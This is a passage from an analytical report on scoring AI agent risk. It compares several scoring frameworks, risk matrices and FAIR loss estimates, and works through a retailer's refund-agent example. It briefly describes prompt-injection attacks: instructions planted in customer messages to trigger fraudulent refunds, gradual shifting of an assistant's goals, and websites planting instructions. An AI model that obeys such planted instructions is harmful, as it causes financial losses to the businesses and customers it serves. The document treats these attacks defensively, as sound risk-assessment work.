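| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | One business function | Whole organisation | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Carries out transactions | 3 |
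| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or third parties | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user or a few | A team or department | Whole organisation or the public | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 3 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
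| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained | Several, all controlled | Several tools or external routes | 2 |

The refund agent is therefore high risk, which ARC calls Tier 3. In *Recursive Governance*, by contrast, Tier 3 is the lowest risk. The retailer could object that an agent with a $200 limit doesn't have full authority over transactions, but the agent would still score 3 for using a carrier's system, dealing with the public and keeping notes from one case to the next.

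The published rules also use the average of the twelve scores. An agent is low risk if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is high risk if any dimension scores 3, or if it is at the top level of a separate five-level autonomy scale, where the user can only watch. Liu and colleagues say averaging helps separate medium risk from low risk.

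The average never changes the result. A deployment is low risk only if every dimension scores 1, which makes the average exactly 1, so the condition that it be below 1.5 adds nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a knowledge assistant averages only 1.17 but is medium risk because two of its dimensions score 2.

Only one combination of scores is therefore in the low tier. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 531,441 combinations, of which 4,095 are medium and the remaining 99% are high. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these combinations, but the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score also tend towards the higher tiers, with four high, three medium and none low.

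One of those seven results seems to conflict with the rubric. The paper's typical transaction agent can make purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. It is rated medium risk, while a decision-support system that only advises is rated high risk because it may handle regulated data. A retailer would get "medium" by looking up its agent's type but "high" by scoring the agent from the rubric. Liu and colleagues do advise users to assess their specific system rather than rely on its type, and they acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently.

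ARC handles human approval better than the Degree of Autonomy score does. If a clerk approved everything the refund agent did, its autonomy score would fall to 1, but its scores of 3 on four other dimensions would keep it in the high tier. Approval can lower an agent's tier only when autonomy is the only dimension that puts it in that tier.

Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their rule is too restrictive and could discourage useful products. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings give developers time to build safeguards. This is a good reason not to average a severe hazard with milder ones, but it doesn't address the problem of having too many agents in the top tier. The controls for that tier include outside validation and continuous monitoring, and perhaps board approval. A retailer that applied them to every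 agent that uses a third party's system would soon run out of reviewers, and the refund agent would wait in the same queue for review as an agent that can change the company's bank details.

### Letting the average decide

An average has the opposite weakness. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score a single action in its context, such as submitting a form on an untrusted website. Each dimension of risk gets a score from 0 to 1. If a dimension applies in several contexts, AURA first takes a weighted average over those contexts. It then combines the dimensions:

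Score = 100 × (sum of each dimension's weight × its score) ÷ (sum of the weights)

The sample thresholds approve an action automatically below 30, call for safeguards from 30 to 60, and send it to a person above that.

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent to email an order history to a new address. The team scores five dimensions with equal weight: accountability, transparency, fairness, robustness and privacy. It gives privacy 0.9 because the address may belong to someone else, and the other four 0.1 each. The average is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 5 = 0.26, so the action scores 26, which is low enough under the sample thresholds that the agent sends the email.

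AURA has a second measure that can catch this. It calculates the standard deviation of the scores, which is how far they typically lie from their average, and multiplies it by 200 to get a concentration coefficient between 0 and 100. For the email:

- four scores lie 0.16 below the average and one lies 0.64 above it
- the average of the squared distances is (4 × 0.0256 + 0.4096) ÷ 5 = 0.1024
- the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.32
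- the concentration coefficient is 200 × 0.32 = 64.

Satta Chiris and Mishra interpret a low average with a high spread as a sign that one or two items dominate, and they recommend reviewing the outliers. That is the right response to the email. However, the coefficient is optional, the sample thresholds don't use it, and the paper gives no cutoff for a "high" spread. A team that uses only the 0-to-100 score and its three labels would approve the email.

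Even the concentration coefficient falls as a team adds low-scoring dimensions. With nine scores of 0.1 and one of 0.9, the average falls to 18 and the coefficient to 48. With nineteen scores of 0.1, they fall to 14 and about 35. The privacy risk is the same each time, but a more thorough assessment makes it look smaller. The highest score stays at 0.9, so an extra rule, such as sending any action with a score above 0.8 to a person, would catch the email in every case.

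The weights matter just as much. If privacy counts double, the email scores 37 and needs a safeguard. Any privacy weight above about 1.33 moves it out of the automatic band, so whoever sets the weights can decide the outcome without changing any risk score.

A team can also count human approval twice in AURA. The framework normally uses the score to decide whether an action needs approval, so approval doesn't affect the score. But human oversight is also one of the core dimensions that Satta Chiris and Mishra collect from other AI frameworks. If the team adds it to the email's assessment and scores it 0.9 because nobody checks outgoing mail, the result is 37. If a clerk checks the mail, the team may lower that score to 0.1, and the result falls to 23. The action then qualifies for automatic approval, and the team might conclude that it no longer needs the clerk, even though the result is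 low only because the clerk checks the mail.

### Starting from a software flaw

Security teams already score software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP has built an extension for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*) and still appeared to be the latest in early December.

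AIVSS starts from the CVSS score of one flaw and raises it according to what the agent is like:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total score for ten properties of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They are its autonomy, the power of its tools, its reliance on natural language, use of context, variability of behaviour, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, links with other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones, but it should stay at 1 when scoring inherent risk.

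In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. CVSS rates this flaw at only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and the direct harm is slight. The assistant scores 1 on six of the ten factors and 0.5 on autonomy, for a sum of 6.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the final score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from low to high severity.

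OWASP concludes that, in cases like this, restricting the agent will help more than fixing the underlying flaw. That advice is useful, but the size of the increase is hard to justify. The assistant has no relevant tools, and the harm is still an inaccurate answer. Its memory and opacity could prolong the problem and make it harder to notice, but they don't make each wrong answer more harmful. The formula gives all ten factors the same weight, whether or not they affect the harm in question.

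The uplift also narrows the range of scores. Before it is applied, OWASP's ten examples span all four CVSS severity bands, from low to critical. Afterward, seven are critical and three are high. A team deciding what to fix first would lose much of the distinction that CVSS provided.

The obvious flaw to score in the refund agent is that the model may follow instructions in a customer's message, which could lead to mass fraudulent refunds. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the flaw has a CVSS score of 5.3, which OWASP gives to a flaw that any ordinary user can trigger and that does limited damage to a system's data. The agent pays refunds without approval, takes instructions in natural language and keeps notes between cases, so it scores 1 on each of these factors. It scores 0.5 on tools, context, variability and opacity, and 0 on the remaining three. The factors sum to 5, so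 the uplift is 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.28. Adding this to 5.3 gives a final score of 7.6, which is high.

Human approval can be counted twice here too, because the autonomy factor depends on whether a person co-signs the agent's actions and the mitigation factor may include the same approval. The effect is small because autonomy is only one of ten factors. If a clerk approved every action, the refund agent's score would fall from 7.6 to 7.1. If mitigation were strong both with and without the clerk's approval, the score would fall from 5.1 to 4.8.

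Strong mitigation cannot reduce a score by more than a third, which is a larger problem for later comparisons. A flaw that scores 10.0 drops to 6.7, or medium, whether the safeguards stop most attacks or nearly all of them. OWASP calls this limit provisional and intends to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

### Comparing the results

| Method | What it scores | What decides the result | Refund agent (illustrative) | If a person approved every action |
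|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of Autonomy | The whole agent | A weighted sum | 20.0, middle tier | 9.2, lowest tier |
| ARC | The whole agent | The highest dimension | High | High |
| AURA | One action in context | A weighted average | 26 for one email, low | 26, unless human oversight is a dimension |
| AIVSS | One software flaw | A base score plus an uplift | 7.6 for planted instructions, high | 7.1, high |

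Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods score different things. A risky agent can perform a safe action, and an agent with little power can have a serious flaw. The Degree of Autonomy score and ARC are the fairest pair to compare, since both rate the whole agent to determine how much scrutiny it should get. They still disagree about the refund agent, given the same facts, because they combine their inputs differently.

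The choice between an average and a maximum depends on whether a good score on one property offsets a bad score on another. A payment that the retailer can easily reverse does less harm, so a good score for reversibility should help offset a bad one for transactions. But the refund agent's lack of control over other agents doesn't reduce the harm to a customer whose address it has leaked. An average lets any good score offset any bad one, whereas a maximum allows no offsetting. For inherent risk, the maximum is usually the safer choice, because the score is used to decide which agents need a closer look, and missing a severe hazard at that point is worse than an unnecessary review.

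A team could still use the average to order agents within a tier, after using the highest dimension to set the tier. The refund agent averages 2.17 on the twelve ARC dimensions, while the advisory system that Liu and colleagues rate as high risk averages 1.42, so reviewers would look at the refund agent first. The order is only a rough guide, since the dimensions are ordinal and the gap between 2.17 and 1.42 has no fixed meaning.

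*AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed format for recording an agent's powers and the risks they create, tests how much the scoring formula matters by scoring agents with two formulas that use different weights. The two rankings broadly agree, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. But when each formula assigns every agent one of five labels, the labels match only 46% of the time. The order of the agents is therefore more reliable than their labels. *AgentRiskBOM* recommends using such scores to decide what to review and to detect changes, not as a certificate of safety.

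### The evidence behind the scores

None of the four methods is based on loss data. To validate a score properly, researchers would have to rate a set of agents in advance, record their incidents and losses, and check whether the agents with higher scores caused more harm.

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulate 17 invented agents to test how a failure would spread between them and whether a monitor can detect changes in their reasoning. The simulation contains no losses that could confirm the risk tiers. They call the cap on tool points a design parameter that a real organisation would have to calibrate. Liu and colleagues call their scores for the seven agent types illustrative. Satta Chiris and Mishra present one sample case, a web agent that signs up for accounts, and list the benefits they expect but don't measure them.

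In December 2025, OWASP surveyed its own expert contributors, who ranked access control violations as the most severe risk, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. In the worked examples, however, goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten. The experts ranked general categories while the examples describe particular incidents, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the survey gives the scores little support, and it isn't independent evidence because the respondents helped to build the system. OWASP itself treats the survey as one data point among many.

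The methods still have some use despite the lack of loss data. They require a team to look at tools, memory and permissions that it might otherwise overlook, and a sudden change in a score can reveal that somebody has given an agent a new tool. But the evidence can't support a statement such as "agents below 15.2 are safe to run without further testing".

### Choosing a method

The choice of method should depend on the decision the score supports. ARC's dimensions can help an organisation with hundreds of agents quickly find the few that need a full analysis, if the team expects many agents to land in the top tier. The Degree of Autonomy score ranks an inventory more finely, provided that A stays at 5 in the inherent calculation. AURA suits automatic decisions about single actions, as long as a severe score on any one dimension can stop the action. AIVSS is for security teams that already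 use CVSS and have a specific flaw to assess.

Before adopting a scoring method, a team can test it on a few agents it knows well, changing one input at a time. Adding a harmless tool or a harmless dimension shouldn't lower the score or move the agent to a different tier. Neither should adding human approval, if the score is meant to measure inherent risk. If an agent that can pay out money gets the same score as one that can only read a public website, the method is too coarse.

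The register should record every score with its baseline, its inputs, and the method and version used. It should also use words such as "high" and "low" instead of tier numbers. "Tier 1" is the most dangerous class under *Recursive Governance* but the safest under ARC, so two departments that use different methods could combine their lists without noticing that the tiers have opposite meanings.

The retailer could use ARC to establish that a full analysis of the refund agent is worth the effort. But the single "high" rating covers both risks in its register, the wrongful refunds that happen every month and the mass fraud that may never happen. To decide how much to spend on preventing each risk, the retailer needs to estimate separately how often each one happens and what it costs.

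## Where points mislead, and how to use frequencies and losses instead

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, each usually divided into three to five levels. A team places every risk in a cell, often multiplies the two levels to get a score, and deals with the red cells first, then the yellow, then the green. The method is quick and anyone can read the result. It works worst when an organisation has to compare frequent small losses with rare large ones, which the retailer needs to do for its refund agent.

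### How multiplying points reverses a ranking

Suppose an organisation scores two risks by multiplying likelihood by impact. One happens about once a year and costs $10 million. The team scores it 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which gives 10. The other happens every week and costs $5,000 each time. The team scores it 4 and 3, which gives 12. The weekly event ranks higher, although it costs only $260,000 a year and the yearly event costs about 38 times as much.

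The reversal happens because ordinal scores are multiplied as if they were amounts. The weekly event is 52 times as frequent as the yearly one but scores only twice as high for likelihood. The yearly event costs 2,000 times as much each time but scores only two-thirds higher for impact.

Part of the problem goes away if each level represents ten times the level below. The team should then add the scores, because multiplying two quantities adds their powers of ten. For example, a likelihood of 2 could mean once a year and 4 could mean a hundred times a year, while an impact of 2 could mean $10,000 and 5 could mean $10 million. With values rounded to the nearest level, the yearly event scores 2 + 5 = 7 and the weekly event scores 4 + 2 = 6, which ranks them correctly. The one-point gap represents a tenfold difference, but the true difference is 38-fold, so even this scale is only good for rough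 sorting.

### Cox's results and their conditions

In the standard mathematical critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs land in the same cell or colour even when one risk is far larger than the other, and other pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

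Even a grid with two levels on each side can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and the size of a risk is their product. A risk with a likelihood and an impact of 0.51 gets the top rating, and its size is 0.26. A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and an impact of 0.99 gets only a middle rating, but its size is 0.49.

Risk matrices do worst when frequent events tend to be mild and severe events tend to be rare. Cox calls them "worse than useless" in such cases, because they can lead to worse decisions than chance would. Suppose that likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75, and that the matrix counts anything above 0.5 as high. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and impact 0.15 is rated medium because its likelihood is high, but its size (likelihood times impact) is 0.09. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 is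 rated low, though its size is 0.14. Every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a coin toss would rank them better. Real risks don't line up this neatly, but an agent that makes small mistakes daily and suffers a large fraud every few years roughly fits the pattern.

Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like to avoid the grossest errors. A project-management blog gives an accessible account in Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). The theorem takes risk to be probability times impact and sets three conditions:

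- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- A small rise in likelihood and impact never takes a risk straight from green to red.
- Cells that contain equally large risks have the same colour, at least where that colour is red or green.

A matrix that meets all three conditions must have green cells throughout its lowest likelihood row and its lowest impact column, and no red cells in the next row or column. With three colours and three or four levels on each side, only one colouring is possible. The lowest likelihood row includes events that have almost no chance of happening, so none of its cells can be reliably red. For the refund agent, on a five-level scale with equal steps, a fraud with a 5% chance of happening in a month falls in the lowest row and is green however much it costs. Colouring that cell red out of caution would break at least one of the conditions.

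The inputs are a separate weakness. Cox points out that two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk, because placing an uncertain loss in a severity category takes judgment. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), the measurement specialist Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4, so most risks in a 25-cell matrix may fall into just four cells. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) draws the strongest conclusion from this literature, arguing that ranges of real quantities and probability distributions should replace points.

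### What defenders of the matrix reply

The risk practitioner Julian Talbot accepts most of the mathematical findings but disputes how widely they apply. Critics test a poorly defined matrix without the information people put into it. Talbot compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which may be sound but still not reflect how people use the drug. In practice, a team discusses each risk, looks at past incidents and can overrule a silly result.

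Better definitions also help. In a comment on the blog's account of the theorem, Glen Alleman described a crewed spaceflight programme that defines each of the five levels in specific engineering terms for each class of risk. A board then gathers the data for each one. Such a matrix records a careful judgment that people can use without relying on multiplied scores.

The reply has some merit. Cox himself advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments inside them, which is milder than advising against them. The theorem shows that matrices can mislead, but not how often real teams go wrong. But Cox also noted that little research had rigorously checked whether matrices improve decisions, and an appeal to good practice doesn't supply that evidence. Discussion also can't restore the information lost when a $50,000 risk and a $5 million risk share a colour.

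Newer scoring systems for agents have the same problem. OWASP warns that its AIVSS scores are ordinal and that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not equal the step from 9.0 to 10.0 in real impact or money. It tells users not to average scores across findings and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are critical. The advice is sensible, but the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies ratings. Grouping scores into bands also means that a difference of 0.1 can matter more than a difference of 1.9, because 6.9 and 7.0 fall in different bands while 7.0 and 8.9 fall in the same one.

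### Speed, volume and the missing unit

An agent's likelihood score also depends on whether the team counts serious mistakes per action or per month. Suppose the refund agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 10,000 actions and takes 20,000 actions a month. Its chance of making none in a month is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 14%, so its chance of making at least one is about 86%. A clerk with the same rate of serious mistakes who takes 1,000 actions a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one.

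The agent handles 20,000 cases a month, and each case may well take several actions. With five actions to a case, one failure rate gives three very different answers:

| What the team counts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One action | 0.01% |
| One case (5 actions) | 0.05% |
| One month (100,000 actions) | More than 99.99% |

One assessor could score this risk 1 and another 5, and both would be right if one meant the likelihood per action and the other the likelihood per month. So assessors have to specify whether the likelihood scale is per action, per case or per month. Likelihood per month is usually best for a risk register because it already accounts for volume, but assessors then have to update the score when the volume changes.

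Aviation has long stated its limits this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US regulator's rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That limit equals one event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, or one every 11 years for 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times. The refund agent likewise needs a strict limit per action. To keep the chance of a failure under 5% in a month of 20,000 actions, it could fail no more than about once in 390,000 actions.

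These calculations assume that failures are independent, but a faulty model update or a bad feed from the carrier would cause many at once. An average of two failures a month might mean about two in a typical month, or a 5% chance each month of 40 together. Both patterns have the same average, but the second produces fewer bad months, and those months are much worse.

### Estimating frequency and loss with FAIR

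The alternative to points is to estimate how often an event happens and what it costs. The usual method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) describes as one of the most established quantitative frameworks for cyber risk. The Open Group consortium publishes FAIR as two standards. FAIR defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" within a set period. This definition covers only losses, whereas ISO 31000 also includes gains.

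An analysis begins with a loss scenario, a sentence stating who bears the loss, what causes it and what happens. The Open Group advises splitting any scenario that combines causes with very different frequencies. The retailer's register already has separate entries for wrongful refunds made in error and mass fraudulent refunds. The figures below are illustrative and use the inherent baseline, which includes the $200 payment limit but not staff review.

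**Frequency.** Where records exist, the analyst can use them to estimate how often the loss occurs. FAIR counts a loss only once someone has observed it, which suits a data breach better than a refund. The retailer loses money on a wrong refund whether or not anyone notices, so counting only reported errors would underestimate the frequency. Checking a random sample of past cases gives a better estimate. If staff check 2,000 cases and find 10 wrong refunds, the estimated error rate is 0.5%, or 100 wrong refunds in the 20,000 cases handled each month.

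The retailer has no record of mass fraud to count. When there is no such record, The Open Group recommends estimating how often someone tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose the retailer judges that there is a 25% chance each month of a serious attempt and that one attempt in five would work. The chance of a successful fraud is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% a month. The retailer can base the 25% on its fraud team's experience with other sales channels, and the one-in-five success rate on attacks against a test copy of the agent.

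**Loss per event.** FAIR separates direct loss from secondary loss, which arises when outsiders such as customers or regulators react. Either can take six forms: lost productivity, the cost of responding, replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage and damage to reputation. A wrong refund costs $80 on average. For the fraud, suppose 2,000 false claims succeed, each at the $200 limit, before anyone stops the agent. The loss would be $400,000. This is twice the size of the attack in the earlier example, but nothing in the baseline rules it out.

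| | Wrongful refunds by error | Mass fraudulent refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 a month | 5% chance a month |
| Loss per event | $80 | $400,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $8,000 | $20,000 |

The inherent risk is therefore $28,000 a month, and 71% of it comes from fraud, which doesn't happen in most months. A team using a matrix might score the errors 5 × 2 = 10 and the fraud 2 × 4 = 8, and so work on the errors first. The estimate covers only the refunds. Investigating a fraud and answering the customers whose accounts it used would add to the second column.

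**Ranges.** Each of these inputs is uncertain, so analysts using FAIR estimate a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each. The range should have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. With 10 errors in 2,000 cases, the error rate could reasonably be from 0.27% to 0.85%, so the monthly loss could be between about $4,300 and $13,600.

For numbers based on judgment, The Open Group recommends starting with an absurdly wide range and narrowing it. It also describes a test for overconfidence, in which the analyst imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays $1,000 on a wheel spin that wins nine times in ten. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel has made the range too narrow.

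A Monte Carlo simulation estimates the range of annual losses by simulating the year thousands of times. For each month, it draws a number of errors and decides at random, with a 5% chance, whether a fraud succeeds. If one does, it draws the size of the fraud. It then adds up each year's losses, and the thousands of totals show how often each level of annual loss would occur. Multiplying all the minimums together, or all the maximums, would give a range too wide to use, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once.

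**The mean and the tail.** The refund agent's case can be calculated exactly. The table below compares a fraud that always costs $400,000 with one that costs $100,000 (a 30% chance), $400,000 (55%) or $1 million (15%). In both cases, the average loss per fraud is $400,000 and at most one fraud can succeed each month.

| Loss in a year | Fraud always $400,000 | Fraud size varies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $336,000 | $336,000 |
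| Median year | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Level that 95% of years stay within | $896,000 | About $1.1 million |
| Average of the worst 5% of years | About $1.07 million | About $1.4 million |
| Chance of more than $1 million | 2% | 9% |

More than half of all years have no fraud and cost about $96,000. If every fraud costs $400,000, a year with one fraud costs $496,000, so hardly any year costs close to the mean of $336,000. The mean is still the right figure for comparing the risk with the yearly cost of a safeguard, but a retailer that kept only that much in reserve would run short in almost half of all years. Letting the size of the fraud vary leaves the mean unchanged but makes a million-dollar year more than four times as likely, which a single-value estimate would have missed.

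Two common measures describe the tail, the small share of outcomes with the largest losses. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends both for AI scenarios. Value at risk is the amount that losses don't exceed in a chosen share of periods, such as 95%. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining 5%. The two can differ greatly when an event is rare. Over one month, with the fraud fixed at $400,000, the refund agent's 95% value at risk is $8,000, because 95 months in 100 pass without a fraud, while its expected shortfall is $408,000.

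### Finding frequencies for AI

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these methods to AI. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) treats false statements by a model as a FAIR scenario, with sample inputs of 1 threat event as the minimum, 5 as the most likely number and 10 as the maximum. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) uses simulation to weigh expected AI losses against the return on an investment. The arithmetic is easier than finding the inputs, and the papers differ mainly in where they get their numbers when there is almost no loss history.

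Testing is one source of frequencies and losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers multiply severity by probability by usage. Tests under normal conditions would supply the probability, and deliberate attacks on the system would show how severe a loss could get. Usage, ideally measured in calls to the model, would replace company size. Tests have the advantage of measuring the specific agent in its current version, while industry averages mix careful deployments with careless ones. Trout and several co-authors work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI, so they have an interest in showing that insurers can price the risk. Their method also depends on test cases that resemble what customers send.

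Experts are another source. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, divide a harmful scenario into steps and ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each. They pool the answers through a structured procedure, similar to those used in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, and then run a simulation. They mainly apply this method to AI-assisted cyberattacks, not business agents, but their best argument for numbers applies to both. If a predicted tenfold rise in damage doesn't happen, the mistake is obvious, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is hard to prove wrong.

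*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's logs to estimate a loss for each task, based on what the agent did, for which customer and with what assets at stake. In a simulated portfolio, the average pricing error was $569 with this method and $17,700 with one price per product. The paper's own rules generated the "true" losses in that comparison, because no body of settled insurance claims for AI agents exists yet. Reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by those rules, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. They present the results as evidence about which policies work better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

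Their mathematics also shows which losses don't become steadier at high volume. If errors are independent, the refund agent's 100 wrong refunds a month will typically vary by about 10, or $800. If there is also a 5% chance each month that a bad update makes the agent wrongly pay 10% of its cases, the formula for shared shocks gives a typical variation of about $33,000 a month. That variation grows in proportion to the number of cases, so adding customers doesn't help. Such an update would need its own entry in the register, because the $28,000 estimate doesn't include it.

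### The case against putting a price on agent risk

Critics can fairly say the fraud estimate rests on guesswork. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that traditional vulnerability databases don't track how often models produce false statements or biased results. Trout and colleagues add that public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost.

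The little history available also goes out of date quickly. From 2023 to 2025, incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% on an index that Trout and colleagues describe as too noisy for strong conclusions. Over roughly the same period, the largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims, which the company said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

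Points don't remove this ignorance, though. A team that scores fraud as 2 out of 5 has also guessed its frequency, but in a form that nobody can check. With an explicit number, the team can at least work out how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. Fraud and errors have the same expected loss when the monthly chance of fraud is 2%. If the retailer is confident that the true chance is higher, fraud is the larger risk, whether the chance is 4% or 9%. Rounding also helps, because the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about $30,000 a month, mostly from fraud."

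Attackers are a harder problem because they respond to what they find. In FAIR, the chance that someone attacks depends on how valuable the target looks, how much effort the attack seems to need and how likely they think they are to be caught. One successful fraud changes all three. If the message that worked spreads among fraudsters, the chance of another attack the next month could be far above 5%. FAIR's standard assumption that its factors are independent would then understate losses in the worst years. The retailer can rerun the simulation with a much higher chance of attack after a first success, and should distrust any tail figure from only one version.

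It is better to count some harms in their own units, such as customers wrongly refused or addresses disclosed, and report them next to the total financial loss instead of adding them to it. FAIR measures loss to the organisation, so harm to a customer counts only if the customer reacts in a way that costs the organisation money. If the refund agent wrongly refuses 100 people a month and none of them complains, the analysis records a loss of zero. If someone invented a price for these refusals, the result would depend almost entirely on that price, and a large enough saving elsewhere would appear to justify the harm.

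### When points are the better tool

Points are still useful for a first sort. An organisation with 300 agents can't sample 2,000 cases for each, and it doesn't need a dollar figure to see that an agent that pays refunds deserves attention before one that summarises meetings. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also treats ranking and mathematical modelling as separate approaches.

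Points also suit agents without a settled job. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role and bounded permissions, because only those produce comparable records. The refund agent qualifies because it handles thousands of similar cases. A general assistant that books travel one day and edits contracts the next has no stable failure rate to estimate, so a team may be able to justify only a described level of severity. For injuries and rights violations too, a scale from "inconvenience" to "lasting harm" is often more informative than a price.

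A team that uses points can avoid the worst errors by giving each level a range and a unit, such as "1 to 10 times a month" or "$10,000 to $100,000". It should record likelihood and impact as a pair rather than multiply them. Any high-impact risk should then get a frequency-and-loss estimate, even if it has the lowest likelihood score. For the refund agent, this rule would have led to a closer look at the fraud, which a multiplied score would have ranked below the everyday errors.

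## Testing controls and scoring residual risk

With only the $200 payment limit in place, the retailer expects its refund agent to lose about $28,000 a month. To score the residual risk, the team has to work out how much of that loss its other controls would prevent. IMDA gives no method for measuring an agent's residual risk, although it tells organisations to decide whether that risk is tolerable and warns that some will always remain. GovTech Singapore provides no "standard template" either, because it thinks the assessment depends too much on the use case. It suggests asking how harm could happen despite the controls, and what the controls' limitations are.

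In GovTech Singapore's worked example, the team assesses the risk that a malicious website plants instructions in its fact-checking system. Before adding controls, it scores the risk 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. After adding them, it describes the residual risk in a paragraph but doesn't score it. The team sensibly warns that attacks will keep evolving and proposes monitoring for unusual activity, but a reader can't tell whether the controls removed most of the risk or very little.

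For a team that already has frequencies and losses, the calculation is short:

Residual risk = inherent frequency × share of events that get past the controls × loss per event with the controls in place

The last two terms should come from tests, and most of the work lies in getting them.

### Which controls to rely on

Different kinds of controls depend on different conditions to work. The table lists the most dependable kinds first, although the rank of human approval varies a great deal.

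| Kind of control | In the refund agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforced by the system | The payment tool rejects refunds above $200 | Correct settings on every route to a payment |
| Automatic check by a fixed rule | A comparison of each claim with the carrier's record | Accurate data, and a rule that fits the case |
| Automatic check by a model | A second model reviews each refund before payment | The second model noticing what the first one missed |
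| Human approval | Staff review exceptions | The case reaching someone with the time and information to judge it |
| Instruction in the prompt | "Do not refund parcels that have arrived" | The agent's model following the instruction every time |

IMDA describes a strict version of the first kind at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware, separate from the agent, checks every action against the credential, then blocks and logs anything outside it. Neither a miscalculation nor a planted instruction can push the total above the ceiling. However, staying under the ceiling doesn't show that the right people received the right amounts, and IMDA's account includes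 no test results.

A fixed rule can also remove a cause of error before the agent acts. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires and found that it sometimes relied on expired documents. The team added a second model and a set of numerical measures to review each answer, and the system stops the agent if an answer hasn't passed both after three attempts. To keep expired documents out, the team simply labelled each document with its version and expiry date so that only current ones reach the agent. A date rule is more dependable than a review that has to catch expired documents. But IMDA accepts that some risks, such as harmful content, take too many forms for fixed rules, and that a model may then be the better check.

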